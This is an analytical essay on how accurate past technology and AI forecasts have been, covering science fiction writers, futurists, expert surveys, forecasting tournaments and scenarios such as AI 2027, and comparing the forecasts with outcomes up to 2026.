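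Karnofsky chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He vaguely remembered that people called some writers "the Big Three of science fiction", looked up who they were, and briefly checked that they had made relevant predictions. They were famous for entertaining fiction, and Arb took predictions only from their nonfiction. This way of choosing forecasters is good but perhaps not perfect because, as one reader objected, writers whose imagined futures came to look ridiculous may have been less likely to join the Big Three.

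Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction. Its graders marked each prediction as right, wrong, or ambiguous/near miss, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Karnofsky's figures cover predictions with horizons of at least 30 years, and his hit rates leave out the ambiguous cases and near misses. The rates below for easier predictions come from subtracting the difficult predictions from his totals.

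| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate | Hit rate, difficulty 1–3 | Hit rate, difficulty 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 42% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 45% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 42% | 6% |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use the screen of a phone to study documents and read passages from books. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke had a similar hit rate, but Karnofsky found his correct predictions less striking. Heinlein wrote that we would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold. This seemed correct until Karnofsky found another source in which Heinlein said the cold would be conquered, along with cancer and tooth decay.

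Asimov and Clarke did better on the difficult predictions than on the easier ones, which is odd. This could be chance, since the graders could call only 21 of Asimov's difficult predictions and 24 of Clarke's right or wrong. Hindsight could also explain it, because the graders were guessing decades later how surprising each prediction had been, and a detailed prediction may look more prescient to someone who knows it came true.

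### The futurists on Wikipedia's list

Luu reached the opposite conclusion with people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. All of them did badly, so he added some people he remembered as accurate, to see what they had done differently.

| Person | On the Wikipedia list | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Yes | 4 of 59 (7%) |
| Michio Kaku, physicist | Yes | 3% |
| Patrick Dixon, business author | Yes | 8 of 79 (10%) |
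| Buckminster Fuller, Jacque Fresco, Gerard O'Neill | Yes | Few checkable predictions, none found correct |
| John Naisbitt, Alvin Toffler | Yes | Mostly too vague to score |
| Steve Yegge, software engineer | No | 4.5 of 9 (50%) |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | No | 23 of 23 bets (100%), by his own count |
| Bill Gates and other Microsoft leaders in the 1990s | No | No dates to score, but about as accurate as Yegge |

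Kaku's score covers roughly the first half of one book, and Dixon's covers the introduction and first chapter of another. Luu also graded Dixon inconsistently. Dixon predicted in 1998 that digital cameras would rival film by 2020, and Luu counted this as correct even though it happened long before then. Dixon also predicted that thousands of amateurs would broadcast over the internet from their bedrooms, but Luu marked this wrong because Dixon had drastically underestimated how many would.

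The comparison with the accurate predictors isn't quite fair either. Yegge mostly predicted five to ten years ahead, while Kurzweil in 1999 predicted ten or twenty. Caplan waits for people to say something rash and then takes the safe side of the bet. Even so, he won his 2008 bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020 by only a month.

Luu was more interested in methods than in scores. He thought the poor predictors applied one or two big ideas to everything, knew little about the subjects they discussed, and rarely studied their own mistakes. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that we were adding almost half a year to the human life span every year and would be adding more than a year within ten years. Life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, where much of the gain came from poorer countries catching up. By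 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029. Yegge and the Microsoft executives, by contrast, knew their own industry well. But Luu had picked them because he remembered them as accurate, so their records can't show how often such experts are wrong.

### Did Arb grade too kindly?

Luu thought that it did, and that Karnofsky then rounded its results up further. He made three main objections:

- Karnofsky left near misses out of the hit rates, but a near miss is still a miss.
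- Arb gave full credit to statements that weren't really predictions. One was a series of questions about what computers might do to professional sport, and another said only that something "may well" happen.
- Arb's report admitted that the predictions were usually very vague, yet Karnofsky used the results to support trust in much more precise forecasts about AI.

The three writers together were right 171 times and wrong 218 times, a hit rate of 44%. The first objection could lower this to 37% at worst, if all 69 ambiguous cases and near misses counted as wrong. Luu would have left out the truly ambiguous cases, and he agreed that the three writers would still be well ahead of his futurists. The second objection could matter more, but nobody seems to have regraded the whole set by Luu's rules.

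Arb offered to pay for corrections, and some readers submitted them. One pointed out that Arb had marked as correct Heinlein's prediction of a giant electronic "brain" controlling all aircraft, and Gavin Leech, who had collected the data, changed it to ambiguous. The same reader thought Arb had been too strict elsewhere. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Sputnik flew eight years later, but Arb marked the prediction wrong, and Leech defended this by showing that the passage was about ordinary old people retiring to the Moon. Heinlein also wrote that interplanetary travel was ours when we paid for it. Arb took this to mean commercial trips, while Wright, in *Robert Heinlein's Famous Predictions*, called it half accurate. These disputes don't suggest that Arb always erred in the writers' favor.

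Scoring forecasts with a language model still involves judgment. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, had a model find and grade the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. It gave 7 of the 10 predictions matched to Arb's the same score as Arb had. But the model's first grades were harsher than Arb's, and Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring them closer, so the agreement is not independent support for Arb's scores. The number of predictions found also varied from 12 to 17 when he repeated the request, even with the steadier of the two models he tried.

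Also, most of the science fiction writers' predictions had no date and were given at least 30 years to come true, while Kurzweil's were tied to particular years only ten or twenty years after his book. New technologies rarely disappear once they exist, so an undated prediction could come true at any time in the period and still count as correct. This difference alone would probably have given the writers higher hit rates, even if they had understood technology no better than he did.

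### From a hit rate to an AGI date

Karnofsky concluded only that forecasts as reliable as Asimov's would be good enough to make the idea of a most important century worth taking seriously, and he thought modern AI forecasts involved far more work than Asimov's. Luu replied that stating probabilities doesn't help if they rest on a guess. A model that Karnofsky relied on gave anything from a 34% to an 88% chance of transformative AI, depending mainly on how much cheaper computing would become. One commenter in an online discussion of Luu's study, who hadn't read it, argued that someone who knows the subject can judge an AI forecast directly and should hardly change their mind because of past futurists' mistakes.

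That third position is the most convincing, partly because a hit rate doesn't reflect how confident the predictors were. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the best-known works of professional futurism, and later graders judged about 45% of its forecasts accurate. Luke Muehlhauser examined the book in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016). He took Kahn and Wiener to have been 90–95% sure of their forecasts and thought them grossly overconfident. Karnofsky concluded from the same 45% that they could make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. Both can be true, but a proper score would heavily penalize the overconfidence. At 90% confidence, being right 45% of the time gives a Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time.

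A hit rate also doesn't show how hard the predictions were. Armstrong thought that even 30% for Kurzweil was much better than chance, but when a reader asked what the chance rate was, he said his claim was only a subjective impression. Another reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested a test that would have given a real baseline: ask non-experts which of Kurzweil's new predictions they agree with, then compare their results with his ten years later. Luu admitted that someone whose bold predictions all came true ten years late could lose every bet and still be worth listening to. He didn't think this applied to Kurzweil, whose few hits were mostly safe predictions, such as no global economic collapse by 2019.

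Neither Kurzweil's 7% hit rate nor the 86% figure should therefore be used as the probability that his AGI date is right. His record could at most suggest a correction. If he is usually right but ten years early, his 2029 date for human-level AI becomes 2039. If things usually take twice as long as he expects, it becomes 2053, counting from 2005. But most of the evidence for such corrections comes from other technologies, such as virtual reality and computers built from carbon nanotubes. In 2020 another reader of Armstrong's results thought that Kurzweil had done much better on software than on hardware or biology. Software has since fulfilled some of the predictions that Luu marked as failed in 2022, including computers that make their own art and music.

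## Surveys and forecasting tournaments

Kurzweil's graders had to decide, years afterward, which of his sentences were predictions and what they meant. In a survey or forecasting tournament, everyone answers the same questions, written in advance. This keeps dull forecasts in the record and prevents anyone from selecting only the people who turned out to be right. Judges still have to decide what happened, and most of the questions they can judge so far were about events only a few years ahead.

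### What AI researchers expected in 2016

AI Impacts surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016 about human-level AI and 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a top-forty song. For each task, the researchers estimated how many years it would take to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it chose to. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the survey, noted that many of the tasks were forecast to become feasible within ten years, so the experts' reliability could be checked against events.

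Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked the survey's answers six and a half years later. He allowed a year for a lab to build whatever was feasible, so he counted the milestones the researchers had expected within five and a half years. By his estimate, they had expected about 9 of the 32, and 10 had happened. Several verdicts were uncertain, and he gave a 90% range of 7 to 15 for the number that had happened. AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

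The researchers' Brier score was 0.21. Levermore originally gave 0.19, which still appears in one copy of the post. On 3 March 2023, after a reader's comments, he changed two verdicts, deciding that AI had not beaten the best StarCraft players and that it could explain its own play in a game. The number of milestones he counted as met stayed at 10. The StarCraft change didn't affect the score, because the researchers had given that milestone a 50% probability, which scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. The score rose because they had given the other milestone only 10%.

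The same reader then argued that Microsoft's new Bing chatbot could write a good high-school essay. Levermore agreed but thought it had come out too late to count. Counting it would have made the score 0.24. Two debatable verdicts can therefore move the score from 0.19 to 0.24.

Levermore also tested whether earlier or later forecasts would have scored better. The researchers would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner. This suggests that they weren't badly wrong about the overall pace, but the scoring method was coarse. When the researchers gave a task a 10% chance of being achieved within three years and a 50% chance within ten, Levermore still counted the chance at five and a half years as 10%, which makes them look more cautious than they were.

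A score of 0.21 isn't impressive in itself. Somebody who gave every milestone a 31% chance, the share that came true, would have scored the same, although nobody could have known that share in 2016. When Levermore randomly shuffled the forecasts among the milestones once, the score rose to 0.31, but the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. The researchers had only a rough idea of which tasks would come first.

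Scott Alexander, who judged the milestones himself in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, was amazed by the researchers' accuracy. By his count, their 50% dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six. The only 90% forecast that had failed was that AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds. Levermore thought AI hadn't done so mostly because no lab had seriously tried.

The 2022 survey makes the 2016 result look more like luck. The reader who had prompted the correction complained that researchers in the 2022 survey still expected several milestones to be five years away, although ChatGPT reached them within months. AI had reached at least one of the milestones before the survey came out.

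The cut-off date also helped the 2016 group. Their 50% date for AI that could generate and prove top theorems was 2066. This forecast barely worsens their score in Levermore's table, because AI couldn't generate and prove such theorems by 2023. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics.

### Superforecasters against experts

Unlike the 2016 survey, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had two groups answer the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters, who had a proven record of accuracy on short-range and mostly geopolitical questions, and 89 experts on AI and other threats to humanity. Participants worked in teams, and the organizers gave prizes for well-argued explanations. The organizers could not wait until 2060 to pay the most accurate forecasters,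 so for distant dates they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say.

Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports forecasts for "advanced AI", defined as a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, answer questions well in many expert fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range of 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, with a range of 2029 to 2097. Only nine AI specialists answered, and their median was also 2046.

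Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion, even though both had incentives to share their best arguments.

The superforecasters' views on more distant questions weren't entirely consistent. In a survey just after the tournament, they gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. They gave only a 3% chance that this would happen before 2100, which can't be right because the longer period includes the shorter one. They also gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, with AGI defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labor or something comparably transformative. That is much more skeptical than a median of 2060 for "advanced AI" suggests.

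By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
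| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. On the log score, the experts lead by about six bits over the four questions, as if they had given the actual results 65 times as much probability. That overstates the difference because the questions are closely related, and anyone who underestimated language models would have lost points on all of them. The olympiad question also has the problem Lehmann found on Metaculus. It asked for a year, so it could be scored in 2025 only because the event had already happened. Without that question, the experts' lead is about four bits.

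The superforecasters also badly underestimated spending. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar reports that their median forecast for the computing cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Epoch estimated that a training run had cost more than that by 2023. Cotra had forecast $1 billion for 2025, well above any cost Epoch had found by 2023, so it wasn't yet clear whose forecast would be closer. Many of the tournament's forecasters had estimated the current cost and applied a modest multiplier. Their estimates of the current cost may have been too low, since *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* notes that it was still unclear in October 2022 how much OpenAI was spending on GPT-4.

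Yet across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate only on AI.

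The superforecasters' caution usually works well. The typical participant didn't beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about things that change slowly. AI benchmarks fit neither description, so assuming little change was a serious mistake.

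Sarma and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier contest, in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected benchmark forecasts between 2021 and 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both made forecasts that were much too low at first. By the second year the AI experts had improved, but the superforecasters were still too low.

### A year of forecasts from people who expected fast progress

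Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI analyzed the 421 entries. Most came through posts on X and a newsletter, and the participants were not typical. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Nearly three-quarters had some experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less.

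| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; a human expert scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
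| Americans calling technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were very good apart from Cybench, and they erred in both directions, so this group did not share the superforecasters' bias, at least in 2025. Yet even these bullish forecasters guessed barely half the true revenue, partly because the survey gave them an OpenAI revenue figure from August 2024. But tripling the correct figure for the end of 2024 would have given only $19.2 billion, and that was at the high end of the growth many of them expected. Revenue actually grew about 4.8 times in the year.

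They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Forecasters doubted that a model could give novices much help with biological weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the medians have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time.

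People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. Their predictions were slightly less accurate, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

### The LEAP panel and Todd's comparison

The LEAP panel, whose AGI forecast appeared earlier, regularly answers questions like these. It has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert expected AI to assist in 18% of American work hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time. Nearly all the panel's forecasts were far more cautious than AI company heads' warnings of imminent superintelligence. The experts also disagreed widely. About half of the total spread in their forecasts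 came from this disagreement, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025. In October 2026 Todd compared his own forecasts and the panel's with events.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
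| Time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

METR's time horizon measures how long a task AI can handle, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Todd had forecast more progress than most of the panel on both benchmarks, so the typical panelist was even further off than he was.

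Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that only company leaders had been mostly too optimistic. He thought it would have been reasonable to assume that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months. His judgment of company leaders is looser than the others because they make most of their predictions in interviews and essays, where they can choose what to predict, so their record isn't strictly comparable with the panel's.

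The timing of Todd's check also favored his conclusion, because in October 2026 he could identify end-of-year forecasts that were too low but not yet any that were too high. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may prove too high. Still, the timing can't explain the misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, where AI passed his end-of-2026 forecasts a year early.

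Todd gave two reasons for his errors. AI had begun improving faster in 2024, and he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether that would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that benchmark scores grow proportionally. A rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to one from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

The AI Digest forecasters avoided this error on FrontierMath. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, made months before Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026. They had less information than he did, and many had less experience than LEAP's experts. So whether "experts underestimated AI" is true depends on which experts a scorer means, even when everyone forecasts the same benchmark.

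### The problem expected in 2054

The biggest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carried a $1 million prize. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

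If we treat 2054 as a date with no stated uncertainty and apply the wide conversion rule, the forecast implies about a 1 in 2,000 chance of a solution by September 2026, for a penalty of 11 bits. That penalty is probably too harsh, because the researchers must have disagreed a lot, so their combined forecast would be much wider than the rule assumes. But even a generous conversion would leave this among the worst collective forecasts in the record.

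The LEAP experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. This looks much better than a median of 2054, but it implies only about a 7% chance by the end of 2026 if they thought it equally likely to happen in any year. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and finding something new.

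### Does short-range accuracy carry over to AGI?

The main reason to think that accuracy on AI benchmarks carries over to forecasts of advanced AI is that people often base both on the same beliefs about how fast AI is improving. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected advanced AI fourteen years later than the experts did and gave lower probabilities to all four AI results. If they underestimated progress on the benchmarks because they thought AI would improve slowly, their date for advanced AI is probably too late for the same reason.

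How much this should change our view depends on how independent the four results are. Suppose you had trusted each group's view of AI equally in 2022. If the results are independent, you should now put more than 98% on the experts' view. If they count as only one result, with their average of 1.5 bits of evidence, you should put about 74% on it. The second figure is more realistic. Superforecasters have since underestimated AI on the LEAP panel too. That is further evidence for the experts' view, but much of it comes from the same rapid improvement in language models.

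The evidence that accuracy carries over is weaker within groups. In the AI Digest survey, people with short and long timelines were about equally accurate. In the persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between people's accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risk. That result has limited relevance to AGI timelines, because most of the questions weren't about AI, and someone can expect AGI soon without expecting a catastrophe. Hadshar adds that there is little evidence on whether superforecasters' skill extends to technical subjects or to dates decades away.

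People can also expect AGI to arrive late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. Ege Erdil had argued for multi-decade timelines, while Eli Lifland had much shorter ones. As Epoch AI points out, a crucial difference between them is that Erdil considers benchmarks weaker evidence of how close AI is to replacing workers. A jump in FrontierMath scores doesn't count against that view, and a contest to forecast benchmark scores can't test it.

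Economic results should be a better test of Erdil's view, and the cautious forecasts of them were partly right. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. But this favors long timelines only slightly, because many people with short timelines expected the same. In March 2025, for example, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. AI revenue, which shows what customers will pay for AI, has grown faster than almost everyone predicted, including people who expected AGI very soon.

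So the short-range record is a good reason to distrust a late date from someone who also expected slow progress on benchmarks. It is a much weaker reason to distrust a late date like Erdil's, and it doesn't help us choose among the early dates.

The tournament's next set of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. The experts will score 3.2 bits better than the superforecasters on this question if he has, while the superforecasters will score only 0.1 bits better if he hasn't.

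## Scenarios and public claims graded against 2025 and 2026

Panel members answer questions that somebody else wrote, but most of the best-known AI forecasts come from people who chose their own subject and published a scenario, an essay or a post. Graders have checked many of these forecasts against 2025 and 2026, and their results seem to contradict the results for panels. A yearly collection of public claims about 2025 consists mostly of overestimates, while Todd found that nearly every group he checked had expected too little progress.

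### How fast events have followed *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 makes many numerical predictions for specific dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) grades the ones for 2025 using a "pace of progress" multiplier. A metric at 1x is progressing as fast as the scenario predicted, and one at 0.5x is progressing half as fast.

OpenAI's valuation gives a rough example of the calculation. It was $300 billion when the scenario was published. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion two to three months later, in June 2025, but OpenAI's took six to seven months, until October. Dividing the scenario's time by the actual time gives a pace of about 0.4x. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion.

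Other metrics were harder to grade. The forecasters' model generates many possible paths, some of which reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. METR's time horizon at 80% reliability grew 1.04 times as fast as a typical path in that group. It grew only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the forecasters originally published, but that graph contained an error.

The grade for uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to AI research and development, was 17%. Lifland, replying to a critique on the blog Second Thoughts, said this was mostly because the authors had revised their estimate of the starting level. According to the AI Futures Project, they wrote the scenario before METR published a study of AI's effect on programmers, and so assumed too much uplift for early 2025. Their estimate for late 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start of the year, so the grade barely reflects the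 growth in uplift during 2025.

Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. They got 58–66% by averaging over categories such as compute and revenue. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* explains that 7 of the 15 were about compute, where growth was mostly on pace. If those seven had averaged exactly 100%, the other eight would have averaged 53%.

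The authors preferred the category average because their uncertainty about AGI is mostly about how capable a given amount of compute will make AI, not how much compute there will be. That choice seems reasonable, and it gave them the lower grade. Kurzweil had graded himself at 86%.

The grade has since risen.

| When | Pace compared with *AI 2027* | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 65% | Predictions for 2025, averaged by category |
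| July 2026 | About 75% | Preliminary analysis of newer data |
| August 2026 | 70–90% | A revised set of predictions |
| November 2026 | 5 months ahead | How much AI speeds up AI progress, and nothing else |

The August figure comes from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Some of the rise may come from a change in which predictions were graded. The authors dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which presumably included one of their worst misses, a forecast of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified when the best real score was 74.5%. But they also dropped the compute predictions for late 2025, which had probably raised the earlier average, so the net effect is unclear.

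The November figure, which Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's report on Anthropic, covers one quantity rather than the whole scenario. That quantity is very close to uplift, the metric that had scored 17% nine months earlier. AI progress may have sped up that much, but such a large swing also suggests that nobody can measure this quantity well yet.

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same progress would come 32 to 49 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. At last summer's 75% pace, full coding automation would come in mid-2027.

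The three forecasters who did the grading still disagreed about when the Automated Coder would arrive, even though they had the same grades. In August, their medians were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland).

Most of the scenario's qualitative claims about 2025 held up, but some were easy to get right. The authors admit that their account of how companies train models was already true when they wrote it. They expected the leading company to be 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was more like 0 to 2 months. They also imagined the Chinese government pooling the country's AI projects in mid-2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* counts this as a miss, though the authors were about right that Chinese models would be six months behind American ones.

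### A scenario faster than its authors' medians

A pace of 65% was close to what Kokotajlo expected, even though it makes the scenario look like a clear overestimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the co-authors, says his median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 by publication. The team kept 2027, his modal year, partly because changing it "would be annoying".

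Events that follow the scenario but arrive a year late are moving at roughly 70% of its pace. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, three years later than in the scenario, which implies a little under 40% of its pace. So by February 2026, AI was progressing about as fast as Kokotajlo's median implied and much faster than Lifland's did. This comparison assumes a steady pace, which neither man expected, but it shows why a scorer shouldn't treat the scenario's dates as its authors' forecasts.

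Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, in order, which may have made it faster still. A story made of likely steps can reach its end well before the most likely date. Suppose two breakthroughs have to happen one after the other, and each has a 40% chance of taking 4 months, 30% of taking 8, 20% of taking 12 and 10% of taking 16. A writer who picks the most likely duration for each will have both finished in 8 months. But the chance of finishing that soon is only 16%, and the most likely total is 16 months.

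### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo had published an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It has a section for each year from 2022. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of the scenario's claims about 2022 to 2024. Its yearly counts add up to 19 that were totally correct, 9 that were ambiguous or partly correct, and 7 that were totally wrong. The totally correct share fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024.

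The grader used the scale that Arb had used for the science fiction writers. Kokotajlo averaged 1.43 out of 2 for correctness (the yearly counts imply 1.34), compared with 0.82 for Asimov. As the grader says, the comparison is rather unfair to Asimov, who was looking 36 years ahead on average. The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and the grader changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, so another grader could easily reach different totals.

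Kokotajlo's technical claims did best. He expected language models to become chatbots, then to write notes to themselves before answering, and then to work in groups that he called "bureaucracies" and that people now call agents. The grader was especially impressed by his forecast that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5×10²⁵ calculations. If anything, the grader thought he had been too cautious about what AI would be able to do.

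Kokotajlo reviewed the essay with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, and said he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years. He had expected far more AI propaganda than there seems to have been. He had also expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did, and the internet to split into separate systems for different ideological groups, which didn't happen. He had expected chatbots to have hundreds of millions of regular users by 2026, but by his count they already had billions.

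In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Cleo Nardo (2026) writes that the technical forecasts in both of Kokotajlo's scenarios mostly held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. Nardo's explanation is that you can forecast capabilities, but not politics, by taking a trend on a graph seriously.

The pattern has exceptions. Kokotajlo foresaw the fight between the United States and China over chips, though he put it in 2024 and it began in 2022. He was wrong on the technical claim that companies would train agents on games such as Diplomacy; they mostly used math, coding and web research. Still, his record is a better reason to trust him on when AI could reach a given level than on how governments will respond. His current forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out government responses, which he has predicted least well.

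### "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay "Situational Awareness" that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. A scorecard made for the essay's second anniversary rated eight of its main claims. Three were rated on track: that AI would outpace college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026, that computing power and algorithms would keep improving at about the same rate, and that investment would soar. AGI by 2027 and a formal US government AGI project were rated still open, and the intelligence explosion and what would follow it were rated too early to grade.

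The scorecard marks only one claim wrong, Aschenbrenner's prediction that open-source AI would fade and leave American companies with a lasting lead. By mid-2026, the best open Chinese models were only three to six months behind. He was right if he meant only that the most advanced models would remain proprietary, but the scorecard uses the broader reading because his essay's case for guarding AI secrets depends on it.

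Jamie Harris's earlier evaluation, *How did Leopold do*, at first included little about China. After a reader objected, Harris added a section on it and agreed that the rivalry was central to the essay. Without that section, the evaluation would have left out most of the essay's weakest claim.

These verdicts can also go out of date quickly. The anniversary scorecard showed AI revenue well below the essay's forecast of about $100 billion a year. By July, according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion. That total meets the forecast only if the forecast was about the industry rather than a single company.

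### Claims that came due in 2025

Scorers can also collect claims by many people and check the ones whose dates have passed. The LessWrong user jessicata does this every year, using what jessicata calls a "convenience sample" that favors specific claims about the near future. Of the eleven claims about 2025, one was correct, one was partly correct and nine were false to some degree.

| Who | Claim | Verdict |
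|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Mostly false |
| Dario Amodei | AI will be writing 90% of code in 3 to 6 months | False |
| Aidan McLau | 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 | False |
| @chatgpt21 | 75% on the test Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025 | False; the best score was 37.2% |
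| teortaxesTex | A model as good as OpenAI's o3 will run on fairly modest hardware by the third quarter | False, but close |
| Gary Marcus | No single system will solve more than 4 of a list of hard tasks by the end of 2025 | Correct |
| Jessica Taylor | AI will probably still fail at some word puzzle that is easy for people | False |

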